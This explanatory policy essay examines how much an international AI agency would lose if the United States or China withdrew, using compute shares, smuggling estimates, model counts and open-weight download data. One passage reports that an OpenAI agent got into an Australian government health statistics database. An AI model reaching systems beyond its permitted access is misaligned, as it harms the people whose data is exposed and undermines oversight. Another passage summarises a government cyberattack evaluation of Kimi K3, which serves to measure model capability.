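# What an International AI Agency Would Lose If the United States or China Left

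## The argument and the situation it describes

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation of states that would set common rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence and check whether companies and governments follow them. The idea gained ground in 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and others suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. No such agency exists yet. One objection to building one is that it might have little to govern if either the United States or China left, because most of the chips, data centres and companies behind advanced AI are in the United States and most of the rest are in China. On this view, a health or cultural organisation keeps most of its work when a great power leaves.

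### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing and programming to running errands online, whereas older systems handled one. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs. Compute is the computing power used to train models and to run them for users. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Because the chips differ in computing power, analysts measure their total in H100-equivalents. One unit is the compute of a single H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia.

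The amount of computation used to train AI models has grown very fast. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Those figures come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), a proposal for governing AI through its hardware by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of electricity, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people.

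Hardware on this scale is expensive and hard to hide, which makes it attractive to regulators. Belfield expected international rules to concern only five to ten companies. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 chips, so rules for them could leave nearly all other computing alone. He acknowledges that his proposals assume more compute will keep producing better models. He accepts that they would lose much of their point if that trend fails, or if training spread across many sites or better algorithms make giant data centres unnecessary.

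### What an agency would do

Belfield's International AI Agency would have three main tasks, modeled on those of the IAEA. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect the companies that build it, and help more countries share in its benefits.

The standards would cover, for example, how a company assesses a model's risks before training it, how well it protects the model from theft, and which tests the model must pass before release. They would apply to training runs above a compute threshold. In 2024 Belfield saw 10²⁶ operations emerging as the usual threshold, which governments would raise over time so that it covered only a few systems.

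Inspections would become more intrusive over time. The agency could first compare what companies publish with what they promised to publish. Later it could check chips remotely. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is doing. Visits to data centres would come last, perhaps much later. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for full inspections until the early 1970s. Together, these checks would let the agency verify a limit, such as a rule that no training run above the threshold goes ahead without notice and a risk assessment.

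Benefit-sharing would include training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public purposes. Belfield wanted the agency to promote the development of frontier AI and make it safer, rather than hold it back. He took this double mandate from the IAEA's statute.

A second treaty would help the agency press states to comply. Belfield calls it a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Stockpiling would do little to help a state avoid this pressure, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. The treaty would need few parties to work, since the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

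The design depends heavily on the United States, whose export controls give it leverage and whose alliances hold the group together. It depends less on China. Belfield saw the appeal of a single forum for all the main AI states, which would lower the temptation to undercut one another on safety. But he thought that general hostility between the two governments, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage could each prevent it, and that an agency of US allies without China was more likely. The closest proposal to his is the International AI Organisation, which Robert Trager and colleagues put forward in 2023. It would certify whole jurisdictions, while Belfield's agency would look at particular firms and computing clusters. Guterres goes further than Belfield in wanting the countries that lead in AI to share what they learn about safety risks, which makes little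 sense unless both Washington and Beijing take part.

### Leaving, staying out and cheating

Exit here means a member state's formal withdrawal from an agency or treaty, as when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A state can also escape the rules by never joining, as India did, or by breaking them while still a member, as Iraq did when it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s.

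What an agency can do next depends on whether a state cheats, leaves or never joined. When a member cheats, the agency still has a legal claim on it, so inspectors can demand entry and other members can declare a breach. Leaving ends that claim, at least for the future. If a state never joined, the agency loses nothing, because it never had that state's data centres under inspection, though the gap in the rules may be just as wide.

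Belfield proposes monitoring to deal with members that cheat, and chip restrictions for countries outside the agency. A member that left would face those restrictions. This is a serious threat to a country that imports all its AI chips, but it looks weak against the United States, since it relies on American suppliers and export controls. China falls somewhere between. The 2024 controls already barred it from buying advanced chips, so losing access would hurt China only if membership had first restored that access.

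### The argument in four premises

Here, "the leading states" means the United States and China. An agency's "governed activity" is whatever its rules apply to, such as large training runs or data centres. Its "coverage" is the share of the world's governed activity that lies within its member states.

1. Frontier AI capacity sits mainly in two states, the United States and China.
2. An agency governs only what lies within the reach of its members.
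3. The exit of one leading state therefore removes most of what the agency governs, whereas an exit from a health or cultural body leaves most of that body's field in place.
4. The remaining members cannot make up the loss.

The conclusion is that an international AI agency would lose most of its value if either leading state left.

The third premise does not follow from the first two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one leading state has 70% of the world's governed activity, the other has 15%, and all other countries share the last 15%. The two leading states together have 85%, so premise 1 is true. Yet an agency that included every country would lose 70 points of coverage if the first state left and only 15 if the second did. Premise 3 holds for both states only if each has a very large share by itself, which premise 1 does not establish. The loss also depends on which countries belong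 to the agency at the start. Belfield's agency of US allies would start with only one leading state, so it would have none if the United States left.

Premise 2 is complicated by the fact that a government's authority can extend beyond its border. The US rules that Belfield describes required American companies to report large foreign cloud computing jobs on data centres they owned. The US and Norwegian governments both have authority over an American company's data centre in Norway. If the United States left an agency and Norway stayed, the data centre would still be in a member state, but its owner would answer to a government outside the agency.

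The contrast in premise 3 rests on how widely each field is spread. Patients, hospitals, outbreaks and monuments are everywhere. When a rich state leaves a health organisation, it takes money and expertise with it, but most of the world's patients live elsewhere. Frontier training runs happen in only a few places, so an agency that needs to watch just ten companies can lose half of what it oversees when one state leaves. This is awkward for defenders of an agency, because the same concentration is what makes inspection practical.

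The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the premise most open to dispute. An offset is anything the remaining members can do to restore the coverage or influence they lost. Some remaining members would be allied compute holders, meaning states other than the leading two that host a good deal of AI compute. Others would be chokepoint states, home to chip-production suppliers that cannot be quickly replaced. All of them have markets where AI companies want to sell. If these assets provide a large enough offset, the conclusion can be false even if the first three premises are true.

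### The position in late 2026

The argument concerns a state that joins an international AI agency and then leaves. As of December 2026, the United States is not close to joining one. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the official position at a summit in New Delhi in February: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

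Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve particular people with particular needs. He said central control would slow the adoption of AI, and a policy built around speculative risks would protect established companies and shut developing countries out. He also warned that AI must not go the way of nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that the world left unused for decades. Belfield sees the same history as a success worth copying. Instead of an agency, Kratsios offered American chips, models and finance to countries that want their own AI infrastructure. The offer also affects which camp those countries choose.

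The speech offers no way to deal with harms that cross borders, and that omission became harder to defend as the year went on. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had got into a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses that disclosure alongside the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, held the same day. Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

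President Trump has taken the same position himself. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

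The United States does cooperate in looser ways. It endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets as a sign that it may accept voluntary, nonbinding arrangements. It also has a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation counts among the year's main developments. But the United States objects to a standing body with authority over AI, such as an agency like Belfield's.

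China speaks much more warmly of global governance than the United States does. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI was "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Beijing has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), as well as Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

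More countries followed, including Vietnam and Iran on 31 July. By 10 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operational. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and China says that it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries. Those aims do not include inspection or limits on training. If China left, the organisation would lose its founder and host, but Chinese laboratories would not be freed from any controls, because the organisation has announced none.

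Other governments want something with more authority. In September, about twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI. The United States also stayed out of that effort (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish "independent, credible oversight". He said countries needed a shared understanding of the risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

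No international agency has binding powers over frontier AI, so nobody can yet observe what would happen if a country left one. The European Union's AI Act does bind companies, but it is the law of a single bloc. If governments kept to Guterres's timetable, they would finish their framework in November 2027, more than a year before Trump's term ends. Unless the US government changes its position, any agency the framework creates will start without the United States.

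## How concentrated frontier AI capacity is

The first premise is that frontier AI capacity sits mainly in the United States and China. "Capacity" could mean where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them or who builds the leading models, and each of these can involve a different country. If an American cloud company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The difference would matter to an agency because its inspectors would need permission from the government of the country where a data centre is located, while its safety standards would apply to whoever develops the model.

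### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models, released this estimate in October 2026. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes for itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18% or so.

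*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that the method relies on a bottleneck in production. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and prepares it for a circuit board. Customs records show where the chips go next. Chips that China both makes and uses cross no border, so the analysts add them from production data. The result is an estimate because customs forms record the type and value of goods, and the analysts have to work out how much compute a shipment of servers contains. Servers can also move on to another country without a matching record.

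The American share of compute is growing. 何 reported that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of its compute. Many of China's chips are weaker models, partly because of US export controls, and its average AI chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's, and it can make fewer of them.

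The largest data centres show the same disparity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, with the biggest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the Huawei campus and examined the cooling equipment on each building. They used the type, size and number of the units to estimate how much heat a building could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. They inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened.

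This gave them an estimate of roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of the compute of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about two and a half times as much as an H100. Horinger therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the interval. Cottier and Bye searched widely for larger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

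### Who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also estimates who owns the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced. It divides the number produced among owners using company accounts, capital spending, outside analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centres.

Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, and their share had fallen over time.

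The five companies' 71% and the 72% of compute located in the United States are close only by coincidence. The companies have data centres abroad, and the United States also hosts chips that belong to others, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Because CoreWeave and xAI are also American, total American ownership is higher than 71%.

Both estimates measure compute in H100-equivalents, which are based on the manufacturer's specified peak speed for each chip. Actual speed depends on the task and the software. Epoch AI cautions that this matters particularly for China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of compute by this measure but perhaps not in practice.

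The companies best known for frontier AI own only some of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

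Google and Meta are harder to assess because they also use their AI compute for other things. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with older products. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI guesses that each company's frontier laboratory uses about half of its parent's compute, and that the two laboratories together use 15% of the world's compute.

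The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10% to 15%. The range is wide because chips take months to install, so of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, only 12 to 16 million may have been running. The compute not used by the five laboratories went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI such as video generation, robotics and biology.

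An agency for frontier AI would therefore govern less compute than the totals for all AI imply, and a larger share of it would be American. Epoch AI thinks these five developers probably have the most compute in the world, and all five are American. If so, no Chinese developer had as much compute as xAI, which had the least of the three developers whose compute can be estimated directly.

The company using a data centre can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, in a deal that also covers part of Colossus 2 and could reach $15 billion a year. The chips stayed in Memphis under the same owner, but a competitor now trains and runs its models on them. An agency would have to update its records after every such deal if it organised them by developer, but not if it organised them by building.

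The frontier laboratories' share is also growing. Each year, OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled while the world's total has tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI compute and kept up that pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch offers this as a simple illustration, not a forecast, and notes that the required spending may not be possible. But it shows how two American companies could come to use most of the world's AI compute.

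### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The ownership figures understate China's position because they leave out two ways Chinese companies get around the limits on what they can buy.

The first is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legal supply chains. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where reporters have found dozens, by the amount each might sell.

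Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so the two methods should give similar estimates. Their central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both rely heavily on press reports and on guesses about what the press missed. The first method's central estimate assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling. If they detect most of it, the total is close to the bottom of the range.

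China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chip smuggling would explain the difference, though recording errors could account for some of it.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a higher figure. Its paper *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If those chips deliver about as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's did, that is roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. This would fall within Epoch's range, but the SemiAnalysis figure probably includes most of an additional year of smuggling.

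Smuggling adds substantially to China's AI compute but changes the global distribution only slightly. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to almost 1.9 million, which is about 9% of all the AI compute sold worldwide and only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. The low and high smuggling estimates would put China's share at about 7% and 14%.

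That 9% is close to the 10% in the October estimate by location. The customs method may already count many smuggled chips, since Chinese records showed the servers from Malaysia. If it misses all smuggled chips, China's real share would be closer to 13%, and the American lead would shrink from about seven times to between five and six times.

Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which US export controls generally allow unless the customer is under sanctions or uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. Foreign clouds gave China access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures relayed in a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is more than half of what China had at home at the end of 2025, so counting only the chips in China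 greatly understates the compute available to Chinese developers.

Owners of chips smuggled into China have good reason to hide them from any register an agency might keep. But the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are in countries whose governments could let inspectors in, whatever Beijing decided.

### Why the published figures differ

Several figures for the two countries' shares are in circulation, and writers often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

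| What is counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Performance of known AI clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Power capacity of all data centres | End of 2026 | 56 GW, about half | Over 24 GW, about a fifth |

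The 75% and 15% come from Epoch AI's survey of clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on the same task. The survey is only a sample because it covers the sites Epoch could identify. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Epoch's survey gives China a larger share than the customs estimate does, possibly because it missed some American clusters, though any Chinese clusters it missed would lower China's share. The survey also predates most of the compute in the October 2026 estimate. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and more has been added since, mainly in the United States.

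Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China "control about ninety per cent" of the computing power behind frontier systems, citing an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The survey's figures of 75% and 15% also add up to 90%. The newer estimate puts the two countries' combined share by location at 82%.

The word "control" may explain some of the difference, since American companies also control their data centres in Europe and Asia. The five large American companies and all Chinese companies together own 76%, so other American companies would have to own about 14% for the total to reach 90%, which is possible. The 82% figure is the better measure of how much compute lies within the two countries' borders.

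China looks strongest when capacity is measured in electric power. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, more than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and 56 gigawatts in the United States, an American lead of a little over two to one. But these totals include data centres full of ordinary servers, and Chinese AI chips need more electricity for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1. China's power figure is also uncertain, as other published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

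Rankings of data centres need even more care, because many include sites that nobody has built. The two largest entries in Epoch AI's cluster data are a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030 and a Meta campus that Epoch describes as a rumour and marks as unlikely. Each would have an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A reader who mistook these plans for existing capacity could conclude that the United Arab Emirates has ten times as much compute as China. Epoch excludes such plans when it calculates national shares, but people who copy the table may include them.

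A newer list has the same problem to a lesser degree. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the list contains more than 60 very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. The listed sites have about 27% as much compute as all the AI chips then in use, so most of the world's AI compute is elsewhere. A country with few sites on the list can still have many smaller data centres.

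The entry for a single site can also combine current and planned capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the campus building by building. In November 2026 three AI buildings were running, and these are the ones an agency could inspect today. A fourth was due to open in December and would bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth, still under construction, could raise that to 141,000 in early 2028. One report mentions up to 50 buildings in an unconfirmed later phase.

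### Who builds the leading models

The leading closed models, which developers keep on their own or rented servers and offer as a service, are American. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples of frontier models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. China is much stronger in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies such as Meta pioneered these, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead.

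A test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some idea of the gap between the best Chinese and American models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a week after its release in July 2026. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten.

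The gap was wider on harder work. In a set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 was still the strongest open-weight model yet on this benchmark, scoring 32% against the previous best of 24%.

These results cover only cyberattack skill, which may not be a good guide to writing or science, and companies on both sides have released newer models since July. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers would have met more refusals. Everlyn and colleagues rate China higher, placing it "at the frontier of the global model race". They cite Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 among open-weight models, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users. The July test supports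 a more modest view, that China had models good enough to break into a weakly defended network but not yet equal to the best American ones.

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch's database of notable models. The database does not cover every model, and some developers do not disclose how much computation they used, but the estimates would have to be far off for any other country to match China.

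China is stronger in AI models than its 10% share of compute would suggest. One reason is that compute is used for much besides training, so a country with a small share can still do some large training runs. Chinese developers also rent compute abroad. The shortage may matter more when they try to sell their models to hundreds of millions of people, because every answer uses compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and free models must explain part of that gap.

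Governments also have different kinds of control over closed and open-weight models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. Washington could cut off foreign users without controlling any data centres outside the United States. Beijing can stop a company from releasing its next open-weight model, but it cannot recall copies of earlier models that people abroad have already downloaded.

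### One leading state or two

The United States is so far ahead in compute that calling it and China the "two leading states" is generous to China. About seven times as much compute is located in the United States as in China. The five largest American owners have about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies, or about eight times as much if the central estimate for smuggled chips is added to the Chinese total. China also has less than the remaining countries combined, which hold 18%. It is still clearly second because one government has authority over its share, while the 18% is spread over many governments. Older computing powers such as Germany, Japan and France had only a marginal place in the 2025 survey of clusters.

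By location, the United States has 72% of capacity, China has 10% and the rest of the world has 18%, which is close to the invented shares in the earlier example. The first premise is therefore true by location, since the two countries together have 82%. But it would also be true of the United States and Luxembourg, because the American share is enough by itself.

China belongs in the same group as the United States because of its models. It builds the best open-weight models and has its own limited supply of AI chips, and no third country has a comparable set of developers. Any argument that a Chinese exit would be as damaging as an American one has to rest on what those models can do, because the compute figures do not support it.

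## How to measure what an exit removes

How much an agency would lose if a state left depends on that state's share of the world's AI compute, but also on what the agency governs, who else belongs to it, and how much of the field it needs to cover to work.

### The coverage formula

Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = governed activity in member states ÷ governed activity in the whole world

Coverage can be measured in chips, training runs, models or anything else an agency could count, as long as the fraction's numerator and denominator use the same unit. For example, about 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 10% is in China and 18% is in all other countries. An agency that included every country would have 100% coverage. Its coverage would fall to 28% if the United States left, or to 90% if China left.

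The result changes with the starting membership.

| Members at the start | Coverage at the start | After a US exit | After a Chinese exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | 100% | 28% | 90% |
| Every country except China | 90% | 18% | – |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | – | 18% |
| Only the United States and China | 82% | 10% | 72% |

An exit always removes the leaver's own share in points, but those points can be a small or a large part of the agency's coverage. China's 10 points are a tenth of a universal agency's coverage, but more than a third of the coverage of an agency that the United States never joined, which is the only kind that looks possible in late 2026.

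The formula measures the loss at one point in time, but a state that leaves can keep adding compute. If the United States left a universal agency and kept taking 78% of new compute while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, the remaining members' coverage would fall from 28% to 24% even if no other state left. Companies in member states could reduce coverage further by renting chips in the United States for work that the agency restricts.

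Most treaties require notice, so coverage also does not fall on the day a government announces its exit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a notice period of four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He worries that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and members would need to be free of its limits in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, about 72% had longer notice periods. A short period protects members against outsiders, but it also means that an agency could lose most of its coverage within four months.

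### Choosing what to count

Most proposals for AI treaties would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The proposed thresholds are generally lower than those in existing laws.

The level of the threshold affects which countries' models an agency would govern. Belfield had 10²⁶ operations in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for any above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took about 4 ×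 10²⁴, which is four times MIRI's limit but only a twenty-fifth of Belfield's threshold. If China left, MIRI's agency would therefore lose control over Chinese models of that size, which Belfield's agency would never have governed.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The fixed threshold would probably bring in developers from more countries over time, which would reduce the share that any one exit removes. The moving threshold would keep the agency small and dependent on whichever country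 has the largest training runs.

MIRI's draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Because this rule governs almost all AI compute, the shares of 72%, 10% and 18% apply almost directly to an agency that has it.

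Shares of the world's AI compute do not measure what an exit would remove from an agency that governs only frontier training. The 18% of compute in other countries mostly serves other purposes, and Poleg's chart shows almost no frontier training outside the United States and China. If both countries left a universal agency, the remaining members would have 18% of the world's AI compute but almost none of the frontier training that the agency was created to govern.

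China's exit looks more serious if the agency counts models instead of compute. The United States produced 50 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. By this measure the American lead is less than two to one, compared with about seven to one in compute. The figures come from a database run by Epoch AI, whose staff choose models for their performance, historical importance or citations. The count gives minor and leading models equal weight, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both.

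### Open-weight models

China leads in the release of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models accounted for 56% of these downloads, so China's exit would remove more than half of this activity.

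| Governed activity | US share | Chinese share | Coverage after a US exit | Coverage after a Chinese exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location | 72% | 10% | 28% | 90% |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 53% | 32% | 47% | 68% |
| Downloads of open-weight language models | 36% | 56% | 64% | 44% |

The cumulative total understates China's recent position because it includes the years when American and French models were the most popular. By February 2026, developers were building 70% of their new adaptations on Chinese models. In January, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text that passed through the leading open models on OpenRouter, which connects customers to models from many companies.

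Download counts are a crude measure of a model's importance, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Each request for a model's files counts as one download, whether it comes from an automated test or from a company that then offers the model to millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by frontier standards.

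Totals also vary with what the analyst includes. Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models 41% of the past year's downloads, a figure that probably covers many kinds of model that Lambert and Brand left out, such as image generators. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had reached 3 billion downloads, while Lambert and Brand's count for March was 942 million. At February's pace, Qwen would have reached only about 1.8 billion, so either its growth accelerated sharply or the two counts cover different things.

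A safety agency would care more about the most capable open-weight models than the most popular ones, and China also led in capability. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. A Chinese model was still ahead in January 2026.

A Chinese exit would remove the agency's influence over future releases of Chinese models. Models that people had already downloaded would keep running in member states, under those states' laws. American companies already depend on some Chinese models. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, for building products on them (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb,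 Anysphere* (2026)). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, House committees conceded that such models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

If China left an agency and the United States stayed, inspectors could still visit an American data centre that ran a Chinese model, and the agency could still require safeguards from the company using it. Requiring safeguards from individuals would be harder. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of them adapt other people's models and pass them on. The most serious loss would be the chance to test the next Qwen or Kimi before its release. Members could test it afterwards, but by then anyone could have a copy without safeguards.

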